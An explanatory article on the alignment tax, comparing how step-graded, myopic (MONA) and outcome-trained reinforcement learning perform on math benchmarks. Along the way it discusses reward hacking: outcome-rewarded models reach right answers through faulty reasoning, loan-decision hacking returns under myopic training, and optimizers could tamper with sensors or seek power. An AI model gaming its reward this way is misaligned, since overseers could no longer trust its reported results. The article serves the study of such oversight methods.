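# The measured capability cost of supervised and myopic training targets

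## What counts as a capability cost

Capability cost is the performance that a developer gives up by training an AI system with a safer method instead of a less restricted one. Researchers usually call it an alignment tax. A language model that has only learned to predict text does not yet do useful work reliably, so the developer trains it further. The developer can train it to copy good work, reward it for steps that a supervisor approves, or reward it for good results regardless of the steps. Copying and step-by-step approval keep the model close to behaviour that people understand, which is why many safety researchers prefer them. Training on results leaves the model free to find methods that nobody would have thought to teach. Experiments can measure how much that freedom improves performance, but the size and even the sign of the measured difference depend on what the experimenter counts.

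### Five ways to train on one problem

*Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI study by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, shows the screen on which people graded a model's work. The example on the screen is a problem about a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The task is to find the numerator. The steps of a good solution are to call the numerator x, write the denominator as 3x − 7, set x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, multiply out to get 5x = 6x − 14 and conclude that x = 14.

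Under imitation, the developer collects worked solutions like this one and adjusts the model until it assigns a high probability to each next word in them. No part of the training checks whether the model's own attempts reach 14. Askell, Bai and colleagues define imitation learning this way in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They also worry that a model steered with written examples may never do better than the examples, a concern that applies equally to imitation.

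Filtered imitation, also known as rejection sampling or expert iteration, takes its examples from the model itself. The developer samples perhaps a hundred solutions to a problem, keeps the ones that reach the right answer and trains the model on those. Lightman and colleagues did one round of this solely to teach their model to put each step on its own line. The model is trained to copy the kept solutions, but the filter adds information about results. Training once on these solutions pushes the model in the same direction as the simplest reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

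Process supervision means feedback on every step. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI hired graders to mark a step positive if it was correct and moved towards the solution, neutral if it was sound but made no progress, and negative otherwise. People grade too slowly to follow a model through all its training, so researchers use the grades to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores new solutions. Lightman and colleagues defined a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct. They calculated it by multiplying the step probabilities together, so five steps at 0.95 each give about 0.77. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from the final result alone.

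Approval is a different kind of judgment, in which a supervisor estimates how useful a proposed step will be before anyone knows how it turns out. "Try the numerators 1, 2, 3 and so on" contains no error and would eventually work here, but a supervisor who wants a method that carries over to harder problems would rate it below "call the numerator x". Ordinary step grading already requires a little of this foresight, because a step must make progress to be rated positive.

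Outcome reinforcement learning uses no supervisor. The model writes complete solutions, a program compares the last line of each with the correct answer, 14, and training makes everything in the successful solutions more likely, including any mistakes. A solution gets full reward even if it reaches 5x = 6x + 14 through a sign error and then drops a minus sign to get x = 14.

### What earns the reward, and how far back it flows

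These methods differ in the basis of their feedback, which can be a judgment about steps or an observed result. They also differ in their optimization horizon, which is how many later rewards can influence the training of the current step. Discussions of "process" and "outcome" training often treat these two differences as one.

Take a solution with three steps and rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the opening step with

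G₁ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In outcome training r₁ and r₂ are zero and the final result supplies r₃. In process supervision all three are grades. Either way, credit flows backwards. Myopic optimization sets γ to 0, so that the opening step learns from r₁ and nothing else.

In a made-up example, a supervisor grades one opening 0.2 and the two steps that follow it 1 each, then grades another opening 0.9 and its two later steps 0.3 each. With γ at 1, the totals are 2.2 and 1.5, so training favours the first opening, which the supervisor disliked, because it sets up easy marks later. Myopic training favours the second. Training on step rewards summed over an episode is process supervision, because every reward is a judgment about a step, but it is not myopic and can favour plans that the supervisor never endorsed.

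In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) ran experiments that isolate the effect of the training horizon. They gave ordinary reinforcement learning and their own method the same step rewards and changed only how far back those rewards were credited to earlier steps. In their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), each step learns from its immediate reward plus the supervisor's estimate of its later usefulness.

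| Basis of the reward | Later rewards flow back | Each step learns only from its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment of steps | Process supervision with ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
| Observed results | Outcome reinforcement learning | Scoring each step by playing the episode out from there |

Farquhar and colleagues tested the lower right-hand cell on a task of deciding loan applications, using a frozen model to finish each episode and scoring the step by how the decision came out. Reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well but that the designer did not want, returned even though the training was myopic. A short horizon gives little protection if the approval depends on results. Plain imitation is not in the table because it uses no reward.

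Usage is even looser outside these experiments. The research organisation Ought, which popularised the contrast, calls a system process-based if it is built from parts that people can understand separately. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, examines another version, due to Holden Karnofsky, in which no training signal may depend on the consequences of real-world actions. That version allows the AI to deliberate for five hours in a form people can't read before each proposal, as long as it is isolated while it thinks. A capability cost measured for one of these schemes may not apply to another.

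### Why anyone would accept a cost

The approval idea goes back to Paul Christiano, who in 2014 described agents that take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly. In a later essay on Arbital, he grouped them with imitation learners as "act-based" agents and argued that both seem robust to certain errors, because even a system with a vague understanding of people can guess that its user would not approve of being killed. But such agents can also be less capable. In chess, an agent of this type plays the move that its overseer thinks is good, which may not be the best one.

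Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought made the broader case to "supervise process, not outcomes" in 2022. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), part of that work, gives two reasons. First, any measure of results is a stand-in for what people want, and a capable enough optimizer will eventually raise the measure by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions if that is easier. Second, for many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over thirty years, results arrive too late to train on. A capability cost is hard to define for those tasks because the less restricted method has no data. Where data do exist, Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any one metric. They cite computer vision and language processing, where systems trained end to end replaced more structured ones.

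Lightman and colleagues argue that grading each step is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas rewarding results relies on good answers as evidence of good reasoning. They also expect step-graded reasoning to be easier to read. Their safety argument is weaker than it may seem, because a grader can approve a step that only looks sound.

Farquhar and colleagues are the most explicit that their method, MONA, may reduce performance. They describe it as accepting a possible loss in observed performance to improve properties that may be impossible to observe. Their example of such a loss is Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A supervisor would not have approved it in advance. They did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, whose failures they considered limited and still detectable.

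Byrnes accepts that blocking the signal from real-world consequences removes one incentive to seek power, but he doubts that this is worth the lost capability. He expects the capability cost to be very high for advanced AI, though perhaps zero or negative for the models of the time. Suppose an AI that is designing an airplane proposes asking the bolt supplier about its tempering temperature. The auditor's approval can guide the project only if the auditor can pick that proposal out of thousands that look equally sensible, which takes most of the knowledge the AI has built up during the project. Byrnes also thinks that an AI trained this way could still acquire long-term goals of its own, so the developer could lose capability and still face the risk. As he warns readers, his forecast depends on assumptions about how future systems will learn.

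### From "alignment tax" to a number

The term "alignment tax" is older than the paper by Askell and colleagues that is often cited for it. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the spread of the term to Christiano. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) described the cost as added development time, because an aligned system needs extra code and testing. LessWrong's reference entry *Alignment Tax* counts developer time, computing power and lost performance together. Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates a performance tax, a development tax and a tax on time to deployment.

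Capability cost corresponds to the performance tax, with a sign attached:

capability cost = performance of the less restricted method − performance of the safer method,

both on one stated measure. A positive number means that safety costs something. A negative number means that the safer method does better, and OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) claimed such a result for process supervision "at least in the math domain".

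Leike proposes a second unit, the extra computing power the safer model needs during use to match the less safe one. If it must always generate two solutions and submit the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four solutions on a tenth of tasks, he puts the tax at 40%. That is correct if the four are in addition to a first attempt, but if they include it, the tax is 30%. He thinks even a 10% tax could drive customers to a competitor. For AI that does alignment research and competes with nobody, a tenfold or hundredfold tax might be tolerable.

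Askell and colleagues found that even a mild intervention can either lower or raise capability. They placed a long prompt of polite, helpful example conversations before the task. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made their smaller models clearly worse and their models of 13 and 52 billion parameters better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly at every size, though changes in formatting moved the scores much more. The less restricted system here was the same model without the prompt, so these figures measure the effect of a prompt, not of a change in training method.

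### The same two systems with opposite signs

The measured capability cost depends on the measure used, as a hypothetical case shows. A developer trains one model on final answers and another on graded steps, then gives both the same 1,000 math problems. The outcome-trained model gets 820 answers right, but 140 of those solutions contain errors that happen to cancel. The step-trained model gets 760 right, 30 of them by faulty reasoning. The developer also tests a copy of each model saved after a tenth of the training data.

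| Measure | Outcome-trained | Step-trained | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, after full training | 82% | 76% | +6 points |
| Right answer and sound reasoning, after full training | 68% | 73% | −5 points |
| Right answer, after a tenth of the data | 55% | 66% | −11 points |

All three rows are correct. The top one suits a reader who needs only the number 14, and the middle one suits a reader who will build on the derivation. The capability cost also depends on the unit. If the step-trained model gets back to 82% by drawing two solutions and using a reward model to choose between them, its capability cost can be stated as 6 points or as 100% more computing power.

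The gap between the top and middle rows reflects the difference between observed reward, the score used in training, and ground-truth reward, a separate score of what the designer wanted. A myopic method should score lower than ordinary reinforcement learning on observed reward. Farquhar and colleagues say this is true almost by definition, because ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total and MONA does not. A capability cost measured on observed reward is therefore weak evidence that the safer system is less useful. In their coding task, the MONA model scored lower on the training reward but higher on good-quality hidden tests. Developers often lack such tests outside an experiment, and those who had them would be tempted to train on them.

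Experimenters also choose whether to train the model that writes the solutions. Lightman and colleagues used best-of-N selection, in which a fixed model writes N solutions, the reward model picks one, and the experimenters count how often the pick has the right answer. This tests how well the reward model scores solutions that would exist anyway. Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the model being trained shifts towards whatever scores well, including unfamiliar kinds of solution that the reward model overrates. A PRM that wins at selection could lose that lead in training, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not run that experiment.

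A comparison of process and outcome supervision also depends on what is held equal. A five-step solution can carry five step labels but only one outcome label. To make the comparison fairer, Lightman and colleagues stopped grading at the first mistake. Both kinds of feedback then give the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. They point out that the labour is also similar when answers can't be checked automatically, since a person has to find the first mistake either way. But a program can check the answers in their data at almost no cost, while the step labels took people about 800,000 judgments on 75,000 solutions. The comparison therefore favours process supervision if it equalises the number of solutions and outcome supervision if it equalises the budget. They also ran a best-effort comparison, in which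 each reward model got the strongest training set they could give it. The outcome-supervised model's set was about ten times larger and shared no solutions with the process-supervised model's, so the result shows which combination of data and supervision worked better, but not why. To isolate the effect of supervision, they trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and varied only the type of supervision.

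The bottom row of the invented table concerns speed. A method can learn faster and still finish level or behind, and a single test at the end of training would miss its advantage. Lightman and colleagues describe a 2022 comparison on grade-school math by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, in which step feedback and answer feedback led to similar final error rates, but step feedback needed less data. A developer with plenty of labels would put the capability cost of step feedback near zero, while one short of labels would consider it negative.

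## Grade-school math: step feedback and answer feedback tie

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the grade-school comparison at DeepMind. They trained some versions of the model that writes the solutions with step feedback and others with answer feedback, whereas Lightman and colleagues kept that model fixed. Both kinds of feedback produced nearly the same number of right answers, but the reasoning behind those answers was wrong more often when the model learned from final answers alone.

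### The problems, the labels and the training methods

The problems came from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 human-written word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI collected for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. Every problem has a whole-number answer that a program can check and a written solution that a model can imitate. Uesato and colleagues trained on 7,118 problems and tested on 1,319. All their models started from the same pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters.

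They prompted one version of this model with five worked examples, the only human reasoning it ever received. They trained the other to imitate the written solutions in GSM8K. The paper calls this supervised fine-tuning and treats it as process-based because the model learns the text of every step.

From either start they could continue with reinforcement learning, always in the form of filtered imitation (expert iteration) repeated for five rounds. They tried three filters:

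- The final-answer filter keeps complete solutions that reach the right number.
- The ORM filter keeps the one complete solution out of 96 that an outcome reward model scores highest.
- The PRM filter works one step at a time. The model proposes 96 versions of the next step, the process reward model picks one, and the solution continues from there.

The PRM filter is myopic because it picks each step separately. The study therefore includes an early test of myopic training, although the grades mainly reflected correctness and only slightly reflected future usefulness.

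To get step labels, Uesato and colleagues showed people a problem, its reference solution and a solution by the imitation-trained model, and asked them to identify the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. Every step before the first major mistake was labeled "correct", and that step and all later ones "incorrect". Only 21 of 91 applicants passed the qualifying test for raters. After dropping unreliable raters, the researchers had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. A program produced the ORM's labels by checking the final answers of 96 solutions to each training problem, roughly 680,000 in all.

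In the main tests, each system also wrote 96 solutions per problem and submitted one. Without a reward model, it submitted a solution with the most common answer. With one, it added up the scores s(yᵢ) of all solutions yᵢ that reached the same answer and chose

f* = argmax_f Σ s(yᵢ), summed over the solutions whose answer is f.

Ten solutions that share an answer and score 0.3 each would beat two that share a different answer and score 0.9 each, by a total of 3.0 to 1.8. The system then submitted the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer.

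### Wrong answers and wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues reported two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of test problems with a wrong final number. Reasoning error, which they call trace error, is the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. They reported these separately because a program can discard solutions with wrong answers but would keep those that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

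| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Majority vote | 41.5% | not rated |
| Prompt, then final-answer filter | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then final-answer filter | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Prompt, then final-answer filter | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
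| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Prompt, then ORM filter | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then ORM filter | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then PRM filter | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The headline result was a drop in final-answer error from 16.8% to 12.7% and in reasoning error from 14.0% to 3.4%. The starting figures come from earlier systems with other base models, so the improvements are weak evidence about how the two kinds of feedback compare. The system that reached 12.7% and 3.4% was also a hybrid, which imitated human solutions and then trained on the scores of an answer-trained ORM.

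In the table, the imitation-trained model scored 1.2 points higher than the model trained with the final-answer filter under majority voting, and 1.8 points higher when an ORM chose the solution. Replacing the ORM with a PRM raised the imitation-trained model's score by another 0.7 points. Among the models trained further with a reward model, the ORM version scored 0.2 points higher than the PRM version. The capability cost of the process-based method therefore ranges from −1.8 points (a gain) to +0.2 points. With 1,319 test problems, chance moves each figure by about a point, so these differences are ties.

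Answer feedback matches step feedback on this measure because it trains the model on exactly what is being measured. But it also rewards right answers reached by bad steps. In one example, which the researchers chose because the reasoning was bad, a man uses six face masks a day and the task is to find how many he uses in two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

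Multiplying the two success rates gives the share of problems with a right answer and sound reasoning. Under majority voting, this share is about 61% for the final-answer filter and 69% for imitation. When an ORM selects the answer, the shares are about 73% and 81%. Imitation therefore scores roughly 7 to 8 points higher on this stricter measure, so its capability cost is negative.

The reasoning ratings are noisy. Two people rated solutions to 200 problems for each model, and they often disagreed about whether a solution with the right answer contained a mistake. If an error counts only when both raters saw it, reasoning error under majority voting is 7.9% for the final-answer filter and 4.8% for imitation. If an error counts when either rater saw it, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%. The final-answer filter does worse by either standard, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

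The tie on final answers also depends on drawing 96 solutions per problem, and it disappears when the model gets only one attempt. Uesato and colleagues tested this by having the model always take its most likely next word. The final-answer filter got 36.4% of answers wrong and imitation got 41.1% wrong, a capability cost of +4.7 points. The ORM filter had an error rate of 31.2%, 3.2 points lower than the PRM filter's 34.4%. Voting seems to make up for much of the unreliability that imitation leaves in a single attempt.

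Letting the systems skip problems again favours imitation. When they skipped the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident, final-answer error fell by a factor of about five for imitation and three for the final-answer filter. With imitation and a process-supervised reward model (PRM), it fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

Answer feedback needed far less human work. The final-answer filter used one to four tokens (words or pieces of words) of human-supplied text per problem, while imitation used hundreds. Lightman and colleagues summarised the study as finding the opposite, perhaps because they meant the reward models. The PRM used 1,560 graded solutions and the ORM about 680,000. But Uesato and colleagues started the PRM from the finished ORM and adjusted it gently, so the PRM benefited from both datasets, and the study doesn't show that step feedback saves labels. The shared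 origin would also make the two reward models behave alike.

### An answer-trained scorer that checks steps

Surprisingly, the ORM's predictions matched the human step labels more often than the answer-based labels it was trained to predict. On a held-out set of 913 steps, the agreement rates were 85% and 77%, respectively.

Part of this agreement with the human labels could be an artefact. If a five-step solution goes wrong at step four, the human labels are "correct" for the first three steps and "incorrect" for the last two, while the ORM's training label is "incorrect" for all five. The mistake isn't yet in the ORM's input during the first three steps, so its predictions will tend to agree with the human labels there. Uesato and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the last step alone, where the two labels differ only if the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. The ORM's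 predictions still agreed more with the human labels.

The ORM's scores evidently depended on the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. The table supports this. Using an ORM to choose among the imitation-trained model's solutions cut reasoning error from 11.4% to 4.4%, which a scorer using only the final number could not have done. Training the prompted model on ORM scores instead of raw answer checks cut its reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any human step labels.

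If an ORM and a PRM mostly agree, replacing one with the other should change little, so comparing them is a weaker test of capability cost. The contrast between imitation and the raw answer check is sharper.

Later work suggests that the agreement is fragile. *GLoRe* (2024), a paper on correcting model solutions, points out that an ORM's score partway through a solution estimates the model's own chance of finishing correctly. The score can therefore be too low for a correct step that a weak model would fail to build on. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the first error in 3,400 solutions, which allows a direct test of whether a scorer can find mistakes. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested two older kinds of answer-trained scorer on ProcessBench. On a scale of 0 to 100 that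 balances catching errors against raising false alarms, these scored 64 and 57 on GSM8K solutions but only about 34 on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems.

Fan and colleagues also found a way to train step checking using answer labels. Their scorer writes out an examination of the solution, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is right, but training rewards only that last prediction. Training on 3,200 answer-labelled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the full benchmark from 60.3 to 85.2. Training barely improved step checking in another model that gave its labels without writing an examination.

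Their theory gives a condition for this to work:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information that the written examination Z carries about which steps are correct, Y, beyond the model's first reading of the solution, R. H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome D after that first reading, and H_b(Pₑ) is a penalty that depends on how often the final verdict is wrong. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known. Suppose the outcome is a coin flip after the first reading, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the verdict is wrong 10% of the time, a penalty of 0.47 bits. If the step labels determine the outcome, the examination must carry at least 0.53 bits about them. If they leave half a bit of uncertainty, the minimum falls to 0.03 bits.

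In arithmetic, the steps nearly determine the outcome. This is less true of tasks where a model uses tools over many turns, because the model can fail by leaving out something it needed to do. Fan and colleagues measured average gains of only 2.5 to 5.4 points on such tasks.

### How far the tie extends

Uesato and colleagues expected step feedback and answer feedback to agree more in math than elsewhere. A wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a user may raise the user's reported satisfaction. Their grade-school problems were also unusually easy, even for math. Zheng and colleagues examined solutions by Qwen and Llama models that reached the right answer, and found a wrong step in 3.5% of them on GSM8K, 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, about half the solutions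 rewarded by answer feedback would therefore contain flawed reasoning.

Newer experiments disagree on whether training on answers alone fixes this. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) catalogues the flaws in an answer-trained model with 4 billion parameters, including solutions that state the correct value after steps that don't lead to it. In *FAPO* (2025), answer training steadily raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, but the share of solutions with a right answer and flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that answer training does encourage correct reasoning, using a metric that checks the reasoning as well as the answer. These findings are compatible, because if accuracy rises while the flawed share stays flat, the number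 of sound solutions also rises even though the flaws remain.

The 2022 study used a single base model, but *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) found a similar tie on GSM8K with two Llama 2 models. Rewarding final answers gave 44% accuracy with the smaller model and 51% with the larger one. Adding rewards for matching the intermediate steps of a reference solution gave 43% and 50%. These step rewards were a cruder signal than human grades. Havrilla and colleagues also observed that the models explored little beyond the solutions they could already write after imitation training.

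Short training on simple arithmetic leaves a model few new methods to find, which may explain much of the tie. Uesato and colleagues ran five rounds of expert iteration, far less than the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models. They also used about an eightieth as much step feedback as Lightman and colleagues, who attribute their different result to that gap.

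## Competition math: the claim of a negative alignment tax

Six months after Uesato and colleagues reported their tie, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI ran a similar comparison on harder problems, with a stronger model and far more step feedback. Step feedback did clearly better, even though they counted only correct final answers. They concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, based only on results from best-of-N selection.

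### A fixed model and 500 test problems

The problems come from MATH, a set of 12,500 problems ranging from pre-algebra to high-school competition questions. In a July 2023 talk for OpenAI's online forum, Hunter Lightman recalled that the best models solved 6.9% of them when the dataset came out, and that Google's Minerva later reached 50.3%. GPT-4 already solved about 92% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, so that dataset left little room to tell two methods apart.

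The MATH benchmark normally has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. Lightman and colleagues wanted to label several solutions per problem and worried about overfitting to the training problems, so they moved 4,500 test problems into training. They tested on the remaining 500, which they had picked at random.

The generator, the model that writes all the solutions, started as a version of GPT-4 trained only to predict text. Lightman and colleagues trained it further on a collection of mathematical text, taught it to put each step on its own line, and then stopped training it. It wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and every method in the main comparison chose from that same pool.

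### How people graded the steps

OpenAI recruited doctoral students in math and physics who, by Lightman's account, wanted work like a teaching assistant's that paid a little better. To qualify for the main phase of labelling, each grader had to match the researchers' judgments at least 75% of the time on 30 trial problems.

The graders worked through each solution from the top and stopped at the first bad step. Lightman and colleagues gave them the correct final answer because it can help graders clear up their own misunderstandings, but withheld worked solutions to avoid favouring one route to the answer. Graders could also infer from the correct answer that a solution ending in a different number must contain a mistake.

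The project collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. Lightman and colleagues then removed the labels used for quality checks and the steps that graders couldn't complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or roughly 11 per solution. OpenAI published the dataset as PRM800K.

The researchers mostly showed graders "convincing" wrong answers, meaning solutions that the current PRM scored highly but that ended in the wrong number. Each of these contains at least one mistake that the PRM failed to detect. Labelling random solutions would have wasted much of the graders' effort, because a reward model improves little from training on more obvious mistakes. The researchers collected the labels in ten rounds and retrained the PRM after each one. Because of this selection, only 14% of the labelled solutions end in the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps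 are correct.

This procedure needs an answer key. A program compared final answers with the key to find the wrong ones, and the graders could then see the correct answer as they worked. The step-supervised system therefore used outcome information twice, even though its training labels were judgments of steps. On a task without checkable answers, a developer would have to collect step labels without either aid.

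### How the reward model scores a solution

The PRM's score for a solution is the product of its step probabilities, so ten steps at 0.95 each give

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If one of the ten drops to 0.2, the score becomes

0.95⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 0.13.

One doubtful step is enough to push a solution far down the ranking. The formula also penalises length. Twenty steps scored at 0.95 each multiply to 0.36, so a short solution can outrank a longer one whose steps are just as good. This seems to matter little in practice. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the product with the lowest, average and last step score and found only marginal differences.

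At the end of the solution, the ORM instead makes a single estimate of the probability that the final answer is right. Lightman and colleagues trained it on 100 random solutions per problem, which a program labelled using the answer key.

### Six points better at picking right answers

| Method of choosing | MATH: 500 problems, 1,860 solutions each | Recent exams: 234 questions, 100 solutions each |
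|---|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| ORM | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the PRM picked a correct answer for 391 problems and the ORM for 362. Step supervision therefore scored 5.8 points higher, a capability cost of −5.8 points. The standard error of that difference would be about 2.7 points if the two results were independent, but it is probably smaller because both reward models chose from the same solutions to the same problems. The PRM also led with every smaller pool of solutions, and its lead grew with the size of the pool.

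Lightman's talk suggests where the lead comes from. On a hard trigonometry problem, 99 of 100 solutions might contain an algebra mistake. Majority voting would almost never pick the one without a mistake, but a reward model that is good at catching mistakes can discard the other 99. Lightman and colleagues report that the PRM regularly found correct solutions to problems that the generator solves only a few percent of the time.

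Some MATH problems had probably appeared in GPT-4's training data, since people discuss them online. Lightman and colleagues therefore added questions from AP exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and from the AMC math competitions. These exams all came out after the pretraining data was compiled. They report 224 questions in the text but 234 in a table, whose rows add up to 234.

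The PRM beat the ORM by 9.1 points on the exams, but the samples are small. On AP Calculus, the PRM picked the right answer on 39 of 45 problems, and the ORM did so on 31. On the AMC, the exam most like MATH, the PRM led by only 4.1 points. The ORM was also a weak baseline here, because it did worse than majority voting on all three AP subjects.

### What the claim covers

Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax". They added that it is "unknown how broadly these results will generalize beyond the domain of math", and OpenAI repeated that caution when it announced the work.

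Even within math, "negative alignment tax" suggests a comparison between a model trained the safer way and one trained with fewer restrictions. OpenAI kept the generator fixed, so it trained no such pair. That design rules out the main reason to expect a positive capability cost, because a fixed generator can't discover an unfamiliar method like AlphaGo's Move 37, whichever reward model selects among its solutions.

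In his talk for OpenAI's forum, Lightman said that the model did better than it would under end-to-end optimization, which goes beyond what the experiment showed. Later in the talk, he said it was an open question how to use the labels to train models that write better solutions in the first place.

The safety half of the claim rests on argument rather than measurement. Uesato and colleagues had people check the reasoning behind correct answers, but Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. A PRM probably picks solutions with sounder reasoning, because one bad step lowers the score so much, but Lightman and colleagues did not measure how much sounder.

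### The same solutions with three kinds of label

The two large reward models were also trained on different solutions, which makes their scores hard to compare. Training the ORM only on the PRM's solutions would have been a poor fix, because so few of them end in the right answer. Lightman and colleagues tried mixing the PRM's solutions with random ones, but the ORM did not improve.

Their main reply to this problem is a controlled experiment with small models, whose pretraining had used roughly 200 times less computing power than GPT-4's. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM stood in for the graders. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. Three series of reward models then learned from identical solutions with different labels:

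- **Step labels:** the large PRM judges the individual steps.
- **Whole-solution labels:** the large PRM gives a single verdict on the solution, based on its reasoning.
- **Answer-key labels:** a program checks the final answer.

Each small reward model then chose among 500 solutions per test problem. The models trained on step labels did best at every amount of training data, so differences between the training solutions can't explain all of the large PRM's lead. Whole-solution labels worked noticeably better than answer-key labels.

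This ordering shows that two advantages of step supervision contributed to the result. An answer key accepts faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, while both whole-solution labels and step labels can reject it. Step labels also show where a solution goes wrong.

Lightman and colleagues consider whole-solution labels the more relevant baseline because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of right answers reached by wrong reasoning, though they invite readers to draw their own conclusions. The answer key seems the better baseline for measuring capability cost, because a developer who has only outcome data has no step-trained PRM to clean it with. Using the answer key makes the capability cost of step supervision more negative.

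The experiment uses labels from the large PRM instead of human graders. These labels may be more consistent than human labels and easier for a small model to learn, so the experiment may overstate what the same number of human labels could do.

Lightman and colleagues also used the small models to test active learning, which means choosing which solutions to label. They trained a selector on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem. They then built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the most convincing wrong answers and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. They estimate that this was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling random solutions. If the same factor held for the large PRM, its 75,000 solutions would have been equivalent to about 195,000 random ones, still far fewer than the ORM had. Retraining the selector during data collection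 was unstable and brought no further gain.

### Why the location of a mistake helps

Lightman and colleagues explain their result in terms of credit assignment, which means working out which part of a solution caused it to fail. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake, so learning that another one is wrong provides little information.

A made-up example gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose that 95% of solutions to a problem are wrong, and that the first mistake is equally likely to fall on any of ten steps. A right-or-wrong label then carries on average

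−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

of information. Identifying the faulty step adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits for every wrong solution, which raises the average to about 3.4 bits, or twelve times as much. If only 10% of solutions are wrong, the two averages are 0.47 and 0.80 bits, and step labels carry less than twice as much information.

In theory, an outcome-trained system can make up the difference with more data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analyse a learner that sees only the total reward for each sequence of steps and looks for step rewards that add up to those totals. A bad step that occurs in many sequences lowers all their totals, so the learner can identify it by comparing enough of them. They prove that the error in judging a new policy with these inferred rewards is at most on the order of

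H^(3/2) × √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n).

H is the number of steps, and n is the number of sequences in the data. C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given step and how often that step appears in the data. |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails.

n must grow with the cube of H to hold this bound constant, so solutions twice as long need eight times as many examples. An analysis based on how well the data cover whole sequences could have required exponentially more. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome data contain enough information, so any gap seen in experiments probably comes from the training algorithms. Lightman similarly guessed in his talk that much more data might close the part of the gap that comes from step-by-step feedback.

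The theorem assumes that each total is the true sum of the step rewards, but grading by an answer key gives full marks to a solution whose errors cancel out. More labels of this kind would repeat the same mistake.

### Reconciling the result with the 2022 tie

Lightman and colleagues attribute the tie on grade-school problems to the amount of supervision. In their small-model experiment, a little step supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and more step supervision performs better. The 2022 PRM had far fewer labelled solutions than the ORM, so on this account one would expect a tie.

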